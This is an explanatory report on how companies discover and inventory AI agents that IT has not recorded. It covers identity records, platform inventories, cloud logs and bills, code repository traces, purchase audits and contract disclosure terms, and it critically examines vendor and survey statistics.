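Some agents get access without a consent screen. A developer can give an agent a service account, which signs in with its own secret or certificate. A developer can also give it an API key, a secret string that a program sends with each request. A browser agent can use the session its user started by signing in.

| Source of access | What the records show | What they leave out |
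|---|---|---|
| User's OAuth grant | Application, user and scopes | How many agents use the application |
| Service account | Account, permissions and often its requests | Which program used the account |
| API key | Key, and often the person or project it belongs to | Who else has a copy |
| Person's browser session | A normal sign-in and the person's actions | Whether the person or an agent acted |

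A company can list its service accounts and keys, then look for the owner of each one. Okta's *Workload identities* describes an inventory, still in early release, that does part of this for Okta, Salesforce and Microsoft's identity service. The inventory shows each account's permissions and when its secrets expire. Okta considers an account risky if nobody has ever changed its secret or if the team that owned it no longer maintains it. Both are also good reasons to check what is using the account.

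Older accounts are the hardest to interpret. Suppose a program has used the same service account to produce a sales report every night since 2022, and a developer now adds an agent to the program. The agent uses the existing account, so the company has no new grant or key to find. The account may start making different requests, but an analyst would have to know what it did before to recognize the change.

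A survey in Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) found that 68% of organizations could not clearly tell the actions of AI agents from those of people. For their agents, 52% used identities meant for software, 43% used shared service accounts, and 31% used a person's identity. These figures add up to 126%, so organizations could clearly give more than one answer.

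The survey collected 228 online responses from IT and security professionals in January 2026. Even if they were a random sample, the 68% would have a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. Aembit, which sells identity management for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. The earlier Cloud Security Alliance survey also reported a figure of 68%, but that was the share who were highly confident that they could see their agents. An organization can know that an agent exists and still be unable to tell which edits it made.

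Even after the analyst declares the sales script, its edits will probably be hard to tell apart from the analyst's own, because the customer database records both under the analyst's name. Unless the database also keeps the client ID with each edit, an investigator would have to separate them by their timing.

### Giving agents their own identifiers

Several researchers have proposed that agents identify themselves when they act. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines an agent identifier as a marker that shows whether an agent is involved in an interaction and, if it is specific enough, which one. The identifier could be a line of text sent with a request to another service. A customer database could then record "sales agent 7, working for this analyst" instead of only the analyst's name.

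*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes an ID for each instance of a system, such as one user's chat session. Each ID has a unique string and can include or link to other information, such as the instance's past incidents, the instances that created it and the instances it created. If an agent started ten others, an investigator could follow those links back to the first. A digital signature would help a service check who issued an ID, but the service would also need proof that the agent presenting it had not copied it from another.

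Existing credentials only partly identify agents. An API key usually identifies a user or device, and a user account separates one person's agents from another's but doesn't distinguish between agents belonging to the same person. Reid and colleagues also recommend identifiers that can distinguish otherwise identical agents. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds identity binding, which links an agent to a person or company whose identity someone has checked. The link need not be public. According to *AI Identity*, standards groups mostly treat agents as a kind of software workload and give them certificates or signed tokens. One proposal also ties each credential to the agent's owner.

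These proposals would help most with agents that a company already knows about. In the basic version, the business that runs the AI system for its users attaches the ID. The sales script gets its model from such a business but sends the request directly to the customer database, so the model provider can't attach an ID to it. The analyst would have to add the ID, and someone who has not told IT about the script is unlikely to do so.

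Chan, Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that people could avoid IDs by running their own agents or choosing a provider that doesn't use them. Chan, Ezell and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could help find large groups of agents by how much computing they use, but a sixty-line script on a laptop uses very little computing power.

A service could instead limit how many requests a system can make without an ID, as Chan, Kolt and colleagues suggest. If the company applied this rule to its customer database, the sales script might slow down enough for the analyst to ask IT for help. The rule would also slow ordinary scripts, because a missing ID does not show that a program is an agent. A browser agent might avoid the limit, since its clicks arrive through the employee's own session.

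## Checking approved platforms, cloud accounts and code

The sales analyst could have built the same agent in Microsoft's Copilot Studio instead of writing a script. The agent would then run on Microsoft's servers and reach the inbox through a connector, a ready-made link to another service. The company's asset inventory might have a single entry for Copilot Studio, no matter how many agents employees build with it. But Copilot Studio has a list of agents, which an administrator can read without the analyst's help. Cloud accounts and code repositories contain other useful records.

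### Why approved platforms contain unrecorded agents

A company usually reviews a platform when buying it, and employees can then build agents there without another purchase or installation. According to Microsoft's *Empowering employees and protecting your organization through agent governance*, the company's own IT department lets employees in any role build agents without prior review if the agents only retrieve information. Agents that change data or go into the company-wide catalog need more checks.

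Some companies try to keep one central list of agents from all their platforms. Microsoft sells a service for this, Agent 365, for $15 per user per month. Microsoft says agents built with its main tools join the registry automatically, but an administrator has to connect other platforms. The registry can copy lists of agents from Amazon Bedrock, Google Vertex AI, Salesforce Agentforce and Databricks Genie, which all let customers build agents. This feature is still in preview, and Microsoft lists scheduled copying for a future release. If a developer builds an agent in Bedrock the day after an administrator copies the list, the agent will be missing from the registry until someone copies the list again. Administrators can check the date of the last copy in the connection's details before relying on the total.

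### Reading a platform's inventory

To collect a platform's list of agents automatically, an administrator creates a credential that can read the list but not change the agents, then gives it to the program that keeps the central record. Okta imports agents this way.

Microsoft's *Power Platform inventory* describes a list of everything employees have built with Copilot Studio and Agent Builder, a simpler tool inside Microsoft's office assistant. New agents appear within 15 minutes, including unfinished drafts. If the analyst had built the sales agent in Copilot Studio, its entry might include these details:

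| Field | Sales agent | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Creator and owner | The analyst's account ID in both | Whom to ask about the agent |
| Last published | November 12 | The agent is no longer just a draft |
| Orchestration | Generative | A model chooses the actions |
| Sharing | Four users | Who else can use the agent |
| Connectors | Read mail, change customer records | Which data and actions the agent can reach |
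| Connection provider | Maker | The agent uses a connection that the analyst set up |

The orchestration field helps separate agents from older chatbots. Its other value, "classic", means the software follows conversations someone wrote in advance. The connection provider matters when people share an agent. If it is "user", each person supplies their own credentials. If it is "maker", a colleague who has no access to the database may still be able to reach customer records through the analyst's connection.

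According to Microsoft, the inventory entry describes the published version of an agent, so a connector added to a newer draft does not appear until someone publishes the draft. The inventory also has no field for when anyone last used the agent, and its "Modified on" column does not work for agents. The search box covers only the items loaded on the screen, up to 1,000 at a time, so an administrator with 3,000 agents could search for "sales" and miss the one they need.

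Microsoft's two main administration pages can show different totals for the same company. The Power Platform inventory includes drafts but only covers agents built with Microsoft's Power Platform tools. The Microsoft 365 admin center leaves out drafts but includes agents made by Microsoft and other vendors, as well as agents built with a wider range of Microsoft tools. Suppose employees have built 300 agents in Copilot Studio and published 120 of them. The Power Platform inventory would show all 300, while the Microsoft 365 admin center would show the 120 published agents and perhaps 200 others that the company did not build.

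One platform's list also reveals little about agents on another. The Copilot Studio entry might show that the sales agent can change records in Salesforce, but Salesforce's list of Agentforce agents would not include it because it was built in Copilot Studio. Okta can combine the lists it reads from platforms with a list of agents on laptops from CrowdStrike's Falcon product, but combining lists does not fill the gaps in each one.

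### Agents without owners

An agent can keep running after the person responsible for it leaves. Microsoft calls an agent "orphaned" when its original owner leaves the organization or changes roles. Microsoft says its Agent 365 registry flags agents whose creators have left. On a platform without this feature, an administrator can compare the owner IDs in the inventory with the company's list of current staff. An ID that doesn't match anyone on the list probably belongs to a former employee.

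This comparison misses agents whose owners change jobs within the company. If the sales analyst moves to human resources, the owner ID still matches a current employee, even though the analyst may have stopped checking the agent's work. A company can catch these cases by asking employees to hand over or renew their agents when they change departments.

The owner field can also be wrong. For flows, which are automated sequences of steps that can run with or without an agent, Microsoft's inventory shows the flow's creator and does not update the name when someone else takes over. A check for former employees would therefore flag a flow whose creator has left, even if a colleague now looks after it. It would also miss a flow whose current owner has left if its creator still works at the company.

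### Microsoft's count of its own agents

Microsoft has published counts of its own agents while promoting Agent 365. It had more than 100,000 in November 2025. In March 2026, Microsoft's *Introducing the First Frontier Suite built on Intelligence + Trust* reported "visibility into more than 500,000 agents across the company". Employees may have built hundreds of thousands of agents in four months, but some of the increase could come from the registry covering more platforms.

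The March announcement adds that the agents gave employees more than 65,000 responses a day over the previous 28 days. That is

65,000 ÷ 500,000 = 0.13 responses per agent per day,

or about one response a day for every eight agents. Even if no agent responded more than once a day, about 87% of them gave no response on an average day. Some may do background work that does not count as a response. Many others are probably experiments, or agents that their makers tried once and forgot.

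The total also mixes different kinds of software. It may include many of the simple agents that employees can build without a review, which search documents and answer questions. Some of these may lack the loop that separates an agent from a chatbot. Microsoft does not say how many of the 500,000 can change data. A single product can also have many users. Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Puts Agent 365 to Work Managing Its Own AI Agent Explosion* (2026) reports that Cowork, one of Microsoft's newest agents, had 58,000 active users.

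According to the same August article, Microsoft's IT department was still checking the inventory for accuracy and resolving differences with product teams. The registry collects information only from supported platforms, so its total excludes any agents Microsoft employees run elsewhere. The figures show that a large company can find far more agents on its approved platforms than anyone could review by hand, but they are a poor basis for estimating how many agents another company has.

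### Finding agents in cloud accounts

An agent built with Bedrock's own agent tools appears in Bedrock's list of agents. If a developer instead writes the agent's loop in ordinary code and uses Bedrock only to call a model, the agent doesn't appear in that list, and the company has to look for the model calls or the program that makes them.

| Record | What it shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
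| Audit log | The identity that called a model, the model and the time | Calls to models outside the cloud account |
| List of running workloads | Virtual machines, containers and functions, with the identities they use | Whether a program calls a model |
| Itemized bill | The account, the model, the amount of use and the cost | The program and its purpose |

Amazon's audit service, CloudTrail, records calls to Bedrock models by default and keeps a searchable history for 90 days. To record the full prompts and replies as well, a customer must turn on a separate Bedrock setting. Other cloud providers may not log model calls until an administrator turns logging on, so someone may have used a model even if the log is empty.

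Agents that call an outside provider such as OpenAI add nothing to the cloud bill for models, but the list of workloads can still reveal them. A security team can search each workload's settings for a model provider's address or key. It can also search container images, the packages from which containers start, for software libraries used to build agents. Tools in Microsoft Defender find deployed models and AI services, and check code repositories and container images for security weaknesses.

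### Tracing a model charge to a program

Suppose November's bill from Amazon includes $1,840 for a Claude model in an account that belongs to the shipping department, which has not declared any agents. A security analyst could trace the charge in five steps:

1. Open the itemized bill. The charges began on November 3 and recur every night between 2 and 3 a.m.
2. Search the audit log for calls to that model during those hours. All of them used a role called "shipment-reports". A role is an identity that programs can use temporarily.
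3. Check the session name beside the role. If the caller is a function, a small program that Amazon runs on demand, this is normally the function's name. For a virtual machine, it is normally the machine's ID. Here it is "late-parcel-check".
4. Look up that function in the account. Its settings include a nightly schedule and a label with the name of a code repository.
5. Read the code. A model looks up late parcels, decides which customers to contact and sends them emails. The repository's history shows who wrote it.

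In the first four steps, the security analyst finds a program that uses a model, but the analyst has to read its code to confirm that it is an agent. If nobody labeled the function, the analyst may have to search the company's repositories for its name or ask the shipping department.

Calls are harder to trace to a particular program when several programs share a role and run on the same machine. If the calls go through a company gateway, the audit log may identify only the gateway, and investigators then have to check the gateway's own log. A model that the company runs on rented processors appears on the bill as computing time, with no model name.

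The size of a charge is a poor guide to risk. An agent that edits a few customer records a day may cost only a few dollars a month, while a harmless program that summarizes old reports may cost thousands. It makes sense to look first for accounts being charged for model use for the first time, even if the amounts are small.

### Searching code repositories

A code repository can show that a coding agent helped write a program, or that the program itself contains an agent. A search should keep these results separate, because one developer may use Claude Code to write an ordinary payroll program and another may write an agent by hand.

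| Trace | Example | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration or guidance file | `CLAUDE.md` | Someone set up a coding agent for the project |
| Commit signature | Claude named as co-author | A coding agent helped with that change |
| Branch name | A name beginning `copilot/` | A coding agent worked on a proposed change |
| Pull request label | `codex` | A coding agent worked on a proposed change |
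| Model library | `openai` in the list of required software | The program may call a model |
| Scheduled job | A file that starts an agent every night | An agent may run unattended |

A commit is a saved change to the code, and a pull request is a proposal to add changes to the main version.

Searching code for model libraries is only a starting point, because a program that translates text may use the same library as an agent. The next step is to look for code that gives the model tools and sends the tools' results back to it. Some programs call a model through an ordinary web request, without a special library, so the search should also include the addresses of model providers.

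A scheduled job that called a model today is much better evidence of a working agent than a guidance file from last year. The file that defines the job contains its schedule and commands, and the pipeline's history shows when it last ran.

### How many GitHub projects use coding agents

The largest search of this kind covered 128,018 public projects on GitHub, a website where developers store and share code. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) estimated that 22.2% to 28.7% of these projects had adopted coding agents by February 21, 2026. The projects were fairly established, each with at least 10 stars from other users, 100 commits and 5,000 lines of code.

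The researchers looked for the first four kinds of trace in the table, using 196 patterns for 63 agents. They also read each project's `.gitignore` file, which lists what the version-control system should leave out of the repository. A project that excludes `CLAUDE.md` probably has a developer who uses Claude Code and keeps that file private.

They found agent files, or mentions of them in `.gitignore`, in 15,467 projects. Another 12,951 had no such files but did have traces in their commits or pull requests. Adding the two groups gives the lower estimate:

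(15,467 + 12,951) ÷ 128,018 ≈ 22.2%.

The higher estimate adds projects whose developers left no trace at all. Of the 15,467 projects with file evidence, only 61.03% also had traces in their commits or pull requests. The researchers assumed that their search of commits and pull requests caught the same share of agent users among projects without file evidence. The 12,951 projects would then be 61.03% of the real number:

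12,951 ÷ 0.6103 ≈ 21,220

(15,467 + 21,220) ÷ 128,018 ≈ 28.7%.

The true figure could lie outside this range. If many projects with agent files had stopped using agents, the search caught more than 61% of actual users and the higher estimate is too high. But developers who keep agent files out of a repository may be more likely to turn off commit signatures. In that case the search caught fewer than 61% of actual users, and even 28.7% could be too low. Robbes and colleagues call the higher estimate "a very rough approximation" and think they are more likely to have undercounted than overcounted.

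They also checked by hand about 400 examples each of flagged files, commits and pull requests. Clear mistakes were rare, at 2% of commits and a single pull request, although some other cases were borderline. The check shows that the traces usually come from AI tools, but it cannot show how many agent users left no traces.

*Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026) repeated the search in April on 12,794 projects created after late August 2025. It estimated adoption at 71.8% to 76.1%, compared with 26.5% to 32.9% for the older projects. The requirement for 100 commits probably explains part of the gap, because a project only a few months old is more likely to reach that number with an agent's help.

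The newer projects also contained signs of hidden agent use. Commits that appeared to be written by people added a median of 29 lines, compared with 10 in the older projects. The researchers consider such a large increase implausible for people working alone and suspect that agents wrote many of these commits without signing them. However, new projects may also add code in larger pieces because there is more to build, so the comparison is only suggestive.

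A company searching its own repositories can include private code and ask developers about unclear results. Its results may not match the GitHub percentages, since paid developers may use agents more than volunteers do. Many of the coding agents it finds may already be approved.

### Why a trace does not show that an agent is running

A coding agent that works on a project for ten minutes may leave a signature that stays in the project's history for years. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026), a companion paper by the same team, notes that a configuration file shows only that someone set up an agent at least once. The developer may have removed the agent the next day, or copied the project, including the file, from someone else.

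The absence of recent traces is just as hard to interpret. Claude Code has a setting that turns off its commit signatures, and some developers instruct their agents never to sign. Robbes and colleagues examined 500 projects in which signs of agents had disappeared from the commits. In half of them, someone had since added or changed an agent's guidance or configuration file, which suggests that these projects may still have been using agents.

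A security team needs a record of current activity to tell whether an agent is still running. For a coding agent, this could be the vendor's usage log or a scan of the developer's laptop. For an agent inside a company program, the team can check whether the program is deployed, when its job last ran and whether its identity has called a model this week. If the repository contains an agent but these records show no activity, the code may be an abandoned experiment, or a copy may be running in a personal cloud account that the company cannot see.

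## Auditing purchases and contracts

The sales analyst pays the model provider with a company card, so the finance department has a record of the payment even though IT has no record of the script. In a procurement audit, auditors search for payments like this one, then ask suppliers about AI in products the company already uses. The audit can lead them to an agent in a private cloud account or on a vendor's servers, as long as the company paid for some part of it.

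### Collecting and matching payments

An auditor should collect at least 13 months of records, because an annual subscription may appear only once in that time. The IT department's purchase list is a poor place to start. Zylo (2026), which sells subscription-management software, reports that business departments control 81% of spending on online software and IT directly manages only 15%.

| Record | What it can reveal | Common problem |
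|---|---|---|
| Purchase orders | Products a department bought through the normal process | The order may name a whole suite and none of its features |
| Card and expense lines | Small subscriptions and prepaid use of a model | The statement may name an app store or payment service |
| Supplier invoices | Separate charges for AI features, users or amount of use | The details may be in an attachment that a search doesn't cover |
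| Renewals | Changes to the plan, price or terms | Nobody may read a contract that renews automatically |

The auditor next matches the sellers to a list of AI suppliers, including model providers, resellers, makers of coding agents and platforms for building agents. The seller's name often isn't enough to identify an AI purchase. A payment to Microsoft could be for keyboards or for Copilot, and a ChatGPT subscription bought on an iPhone appears as a payment to Apple. An auditor can check both the seller's name and the itemized text on receipts and bills, as Ramp (2026), a corporate card and bill payment company, does to identify AI purchases.

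Many matches will be chat subscriptions or tools such as meeting transcribers. Payments for API use are worth checking first, because they cover calls that software makes to a model. The auditor then asks the cardholder, or whoever approved the invoice, what the software does and who looks after it. The person who paid may not have built the software or be its main user.

### From one expense line to two agents

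Suppose a customer support manager claims $120 for "OpenAI API credits" in September, after claiming $20 in July and $50 in August. The auditor could follow the payment in five steps:

1. Open the receipt. It gives the name of the provider account, "returns-team", and confirms that the money bought API credits instead of a ChatGPT subscription.
2. Ask the manager to open the account's usage page. Two keys are in use, and the first makes calls every ten minutes, including at weekends.
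3. Look at the kind of use. Providers bill by the token, a short piece of text unrelated to the access tokens used for signing in. Most of the tokens sent with the first key are "cached", which means the provider had recently processed the same text.
4. Ask what the program does. A member of the team built it to read return requests, look up each order and refund amounts under $40. The model chooses each step, so the program is an agent.
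5. Ask about the second key. The manager gave it to a colleague in the warehouse, who has adapted the program to reorder packaging.

Cached tokens are a useful clue that an agent is running, because an agent's program usually sends the model the whole task so far at every step, so each request repeats most of the last one. Ramp (2026) uses them as a proxy for agent use in its research on spending. A chatbot that sends the same long instructions with every request also produces cached tokens, so the auditor still has to find out what the program does.

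The auditor found the warehouse agent only by asking about every key on the account. The expense line listed one manager and one amount, and did not show that two departments were spending the money.

### Asking vendors which features are on

A payment to an established software company may reveal nothing about agents, so the auditor has to ask the vendor. "Does your product use AI?" is a weak question, since most vendors can answer yes. The following questions are more useful because other records can check the answers:

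| Question | What can check the answer |
|---|---|
| Which features let a model take actions in our account? | Release notes, and a test in a trial account |
| Which of these are on for us, and since when? | The administrator's settings and their change history |
| What did they do last month? | The product's audit log |
| Whose models process our data? | The vendor's subprocessor list |
| Will you tell us before you add or switch on another? | The signed contract |

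A subprocessor is another company that handles personal data for the vendor. EU data protection law often requires vendors to tell customers about changes to their subprocessors, and many vendors publish a list. If a vendor adds OpenAI or Anthropic, it has probably started using that company's models, though perhaps only to summarize text. A list with no model provider is harder to interpret, because a vendor that runs its own model has no provider to list, and one that gets Claude through Amazon may list only Amazon, which was probably already there as the hosting company.

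Release notes and subprocessor lists come from the same vendor as the questionnaire answer, so all three may share a mistake or omission. The customer's own settings, audit log and tests are better evidence. A test is especially useful when the product has no log of the agent's actions. An administrator can enter a fake customer request and see whether anything changes without a person touching it.

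### An agent that arrives in a renewal

Suppose a company renews its help-desk software in June for 200 users. The product has the same name as last year and costs 6% more. Finance records a routine renewal, and the software was already in the asset inventory, so nobody reviews it as a new purchase.

The auditor compares the two order forms and finds that the plan has changed from "Professional" to "Professional Plus". When the auditor asks about agents, the vendor's account manager replies that the product has "optional AI assistance". According to the May release notes, an assistant can now answer, reassign and close customers' requests, and it is on by default for the new plan. The vendor added a model provider to its subprocessor list in April.

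None of this shows that the assistant has done anything at this company, so an administrator opens the settings, finds it switched on, and filters the audit log for its actions. It has closed 340 requests since the renewal. The auditor gives the assistant its own entry in the inventory, separate from the help-desk software, and names the head of customer support as its owner. Otherwise, someone reading the inventory later couldn't tell that the software now acts on its own.

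A new charge makes an AI feature easier to notice, but the charge can come late. Ramp's *Business Spending Report* (2026) found that 14% of traditional online software vendors had billed for an AI feature in the past year, up from 8% a year earlier. Many had first tested these features in existing subscriptions at no extra cost. A new AI line on an invoice may therefore be for a feature that has been running for months. For the other 86% of vendors, invoices alone don't show whether the product has an AI feature.

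Some vendors bill per user and others by usage. A per-user charge shows that people have access to a feature, while a usage charge shows that someone or something has used it. According to SaaStr's *B2B spend is up 8%, app counts are flat*, vendors sometimes add AI features with usage-based prices mid-contract, so an auditor who looks only at renewals will miss some of them.

### What purchase records miss

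Payment records do not show free accounts, which the surveys of employees suggest are common, or subscriptions that employees pay for themselves. Ramp acknowledges that both probably make its estimates of AI use too low. JPMorganChase's *Understanding AI use by small businesses*, which also relies on payments, leaves out free tools, custom-built software and AI features inside other products. A company that audits its own spending has gaps just as large, but it can ask its employees and vendors about them.

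Purchases made through resellers are also hard to spot. A consulting firm may supply an agent as part of work it bills as "process automation", and a cloud marketplace may put another company's software on the cloud provider's bill. The seller's name won't match anything on the list of AI suppliers, so the auditor needs the itemized invoice or the statement of work.

Software that employees build themselves may have no invoice. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), a survey report by the consulting firm McKinsey, found that 32% of respondents' organizations had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because they could build it internally with coding agents. The figure doesn't distinguish organizations that turned down one small feature from those that replaced dozens of products, and the software they built may not contain agents.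 But each of those decisions removed a purchase that finance would have recorded. Finance still has a record of the coding agent subscription, but that record doesn't list the programs the agent helped write.

Retool (2026), which sells tools for building internal software, reports that 35% of enterprises in its survey of more than 800 professionals had replaced purchased software with their own. Many builders worked without IT oversight. Retool benefits if more companies do this, and its respondents may be more interested in building software than most.

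Menlo Ventures (2025), an investor in AI companies, found that organizations bought 76% of their AI solutions in 2025 and built the rest, compared with 53% bought in 2024. This is compatible with the previous result, because a company can buy most of its AI and still build one program that it would once have bought. If Menlo Ventures is right, vendor invoices and questionnaires should cover most of the AI projects that managers know about, but the sales script is not one of those projects.

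### What spending data show about AI and agents

The best public data on AI purchases come from companies that process or manage other companies' payments. Ramp's AI Index covers more than 85,000 US businesses that use its cards or bill payment. In September 2026, 55.9% of them paid for AI, up 12.1 percentage points from a year earlier.

This is better evidence of buying than a survey, but Ramp's customers, which it describes as "high-growth and tech-forward", are not typical. In July, Ramp's figure was 55.7%, while a US Census Bureau survey put AI use at 21.6% of businesses. Part of the gap comes from the different businesses covered, and part may come from how owners interpret the survey question. Ramp also sells a product for managing AI costs, so it benefits from interest in the subject.

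A business with one ChatGPT subscription counts toward the 55.9% even if it runs no agents. According to Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?*, the index now separates subscriptions, coding agents, and payments for tokens and APIs. Only the coding agents category consists of agents, since subscriptions and API payments also cover chatbots and simpler programs.

*No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, an analysis Ramp published in late November, concluded that people still direct and supervise most AI spending. But spending is a poor guide to both the number of agents and their risk. One developer who spends $1,000 a month on a supervised coding agent adds more to the total than a hundred unattended scripts that cost $5 each.

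A company can check its audit against other companies' spending. In July, the median business on Ramp with 100 or more employees spent $3.39 per employee on AI. At that rate, a company with 300 employees would spend about $1,000 a month. If its audit finds only $60 a month, employees may use very little AI, or the audit may have missed a card program or tools that people pay for themselves. The Ramp figure does not include AI features in ordinary software.

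Employees can bypass the normal purchasing process by buying software and expensing it. In Zylo's data, which cover more than 40 million software licenses and $75 billion in spending, expensed software spending rose 267% in a year, and ChatGPT was the most expensed application. SaaStr reports that OpenAI's API, which is more relevant to agents because programs use it, ranked fifth. The 267% covers all online software, not just AI, and Zylo's customers may not be typical, since they had enough subscriptions to want help managing them.

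Zylo's *The 2026 SaaS Management Index* (2026) also reports that spending on "AI-native" applications, meaning those in which AI is central to the product, rose 108%. The category includes chatbots and leaves out agents that vendors add to older products, so the number of agents could have grown much faster or slower than spending did. Large enterprises add an average of 21 applications a month, so one that audits its purchases once a year could have about 250 new applications to check each time.

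### Contract terms that require disclosure

A contract can require a vendor to report agent features so that the customer doesn't have to search for them. A useful clause would cover any feature that lets a model take actions. It would require the vendor to give notice before switching the feature on, keep it off until the customer agrees, and give the customer access to logs of the agent's actions. A clause that covers only "new AI products" could miss the help-desk assistant, which came as part of an existing product.

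The US government has guidance on such terms in memorandum M-25-22, OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025). OMB is the Office of Management and Budget, which sets purchasing policy for federal agencies. The memo leaves much of the decision to each agency:

- Agencies must decide whether any circumstances justify requiring vendors to disclose the AI they use to carry out a contract.
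- Agencies "should consider" requiring notice before a vendor adds new AI features to a system it supplies.

The memo applies to contracts from solicitations issued at least 180 days after April 3, 2025, and to renewal options that agencies exercise after that period. Covering renewals is sensible, since new features often arrive with them. But the memo excludes common commercial products with embedded AI, such as a word processor that corrects grammar. Agencies decide whether a product is excluded by considering whether it is widely available to the public and whether it has substantial uses other than AI. An office suite that gains an agent could meet both criteria, and the memo would then not require the agency to ask about the agent.

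The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies, has since written its own contract clause. Its March 2026 draft was much broader than the memo. Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI procurement rules would introduce new disclosure and use rights requirements* (2026) explains that the draft would have required contractors to disclose every AI system they used to perform a contract, including those they did not sell to the government, and to pass the requirements on to their subcontractors. After industry objected, GSA published a narrower draft in June. According to the law firm PilieroMazza (2026), that draft applied only where a large language model would process government data, and it exempted AI embedded in common commercial products.

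GSA then issued the clause as a deviation from its purchasing regulation, which let it act before formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The clause took effect on October 19 (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). Because the two drafts differed so much, contractors should check their disclosure duties in the issued text rather than in summaries of either draft.

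In the European Union, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep a register of their technology contracts since January 2025. The register identifies each supplier, the type of service and the business functions that depend on it. For critical functions, it also lists important subcontractors. The templates that the European Commission adopted in 2024 have categories such as "software as a service" and "data analysis", but none for AI or agents. A bank's auditor can send the vendor questionnaire to the suppliers in the register. The auditor can also compare the register with card and expense records. A model provider that appears only in the payments may be supplying an agent that nobody has reviewed.

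However carefully a disclosure clause is worded, a vendor's legal department can in good faith sign a declaration that is wrong, because employees may be running agents that the vendor has not found. Customers should therefore ask how and when the vendor searched for agents, and give less weight to a "no" from a vendor that only asked its managers.

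## Combining the lists and estimating what they missed

An organization that has tried several of these methods has several overlapping lists. The sales analyst's script might appear on four of them:

| List | Entry | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Staff register | "Sales inbox script", owner: the analyst | November 20 |
| Computer scan | Python connected to a model provider, analyst's laptop | November 12 |
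| Expense records | Model provider, $9, analyst's card | November 1 |
| Google permission records | "Inbox helper", a client ID, analyst's account | September 3 |

Adding up the lists would count the script four times, while merging them records it as one agent with four pieces of evidence. An organization can also use the overlap between lists to estimate how many agents are on none of them.

### Merging the records

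Before merging anything, the organization has to decide what counts as one agent. Suppose 6,000 people each use the same three coding tools on their own laptops:

| Unit | What counts as one | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Product | A tool, however many people use it | 3 |
| Installation | One copy of a tool on one computer | 18,000 |
| User-device-product combination | One person using one tool on one computer | 18,000 |
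| Running process | One active copy of the program | Changes from minute to minute |

When people share a computer, five of them can use one installed copy of an agent, so counting installations gives a different total from counting combinations of user, device and product. The combination is usually the most useful unit for a search because it shows whose access the agent has. Microsoft already uses it in Defender's inventory. For a home-made agent, the combination is user, device and script.

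The organization can then merge its lists in five steps:

1. Convert every list to the chosen unit. If a scan lists Claude Code on one laptop as an editor extension, a package and a running program, these become one entry.
2. Match entries by identifiers such as client IDs, API keys, account names and device numbers, not by the names people give their agents.
3. Merge the duplicates, but keep a note of every list that contained the agent.
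4. Assign an owner who can explain the agent and switch it off.
5. Record when each list first and last showed the agent, and when it was last active.

Matching entries across the lists is the hardest step. If the analyst also has Claude Code on the same laptop, matching only by user and device would merge two different agents. If the teammate copies the script, both copies may use the same client ID, and matching only by that ID would hide the second user. When the evidence is unclear, it is better to mark two entries as a possible match and ask the owner than to have software decide automatically.

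Dates of last activity help separate agents from leftover files. On the laptop that Canale and Soulis examined, the folders of Cursor, Ollama and Comet remained after someone had uninstalled all three. An inventory without those dates could go on listing the three programs for years.

### 18,000 agents and 300 approvals

In August 2026, a Fortune 500 company turned on agent discovery in CrowdStrike's security software and found 18,000 AI agents active on its computers, including Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Kiro. The company had approved 300, and CrowdStrike would not say how many of the other 17,700 were shadow AI. Columbus (2026) reports in *Most security teams don't know how many AI agents they're running* that CrowdStrike's president opened a keynote with the case in September to introduce a product called Falcon Guardian.

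The gap is hard to interpret without knowing what each number counts. The 18,000 could be 6,000 people who each use the same three tools. If the company had approved all three, its list would have three entries, and the gap would look even more alarming although nobody had broken a rule. The 300 might be products, people with licenses or individually registered agents.

CrowdStrike says Falcon Guardian identifies where agents run and who uses them, while companies use it to permit or block agents by type. A customer could therefore easily count discoveries in one unit and approvals in another, though CrowdStrike has not said that this happened here. The choice of unit makes a large difference in CrowdStrike's other data. In March, CrowdStrike (2026) reported more than 1,800 different AI applications on its customers' devices and nearly 160 million instances of them, or about 89,000 instances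 per application.

A fair comparison would use the same unit for both numbers. If the company had licensed Claude Code for 2,000 of its 6,000 users and approved nothing else, it would have approved 2,000 of the 18,000 user-device-product combinations, or 11%. ShadowMap's *Shadow IT Discovery* partly explains its own figure on internet-facing systems by saying that the figure compares the list a customer supplied with what a first scan found.

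CrowdStrike also told investors that companies have roughly 90 agents per employee, a figure it attributed to unidentified outside research. At that rate, a Fortune 500 company with 18,000 agents would have only 200 employees, which is very unlikely. The figure probably includes agents that don't run on employees' computers, or is based on a different way of counting agents.

Even if all 17,700 were unapproved, the case would not show how well the search worked. The company chose to turn on discovery, and CrowdStrike picked the case for a sales presentation. The scan covered endpoints, and nobody has reported how many agents it missed.

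### Snyk's claim that companies see a third of their AI

Snyk's August claim that most security programs see about a third of their AI compares two counts from the same scan of its customers' code. Virtualization Review's *Snyk Finds Agentic AI Stacks Outgrowing Model Inventories* (2026) gives the figures: an average of 0.080 models per repository, and 0.241 AI components of all kinds. The claim comes from dividing them:

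0.080 ÷ 0.241 ≈ 0.33, or about a third.

The calculation assumes that a security team can see all of its models and nothing else. Snyk's *Enterprises Are Blind to Two-Thirds of Their Own AI Attack Surface* (2026) describes no comparison with teams' actual inventories. A team would see more than a third if it also lists its MCP servers, and less if it has never listed its models.

The data came from 3,044 customer accounts and about 1.39 million code repositories. All the customers had completed a Snyk scan for AI components, so they were probably more interested in finding AI than most companies. The scan found no AI in 902 of the accounts. An agent that exists only as a script on a laptop would be missing from both the numerator and the denominator of the fraction.

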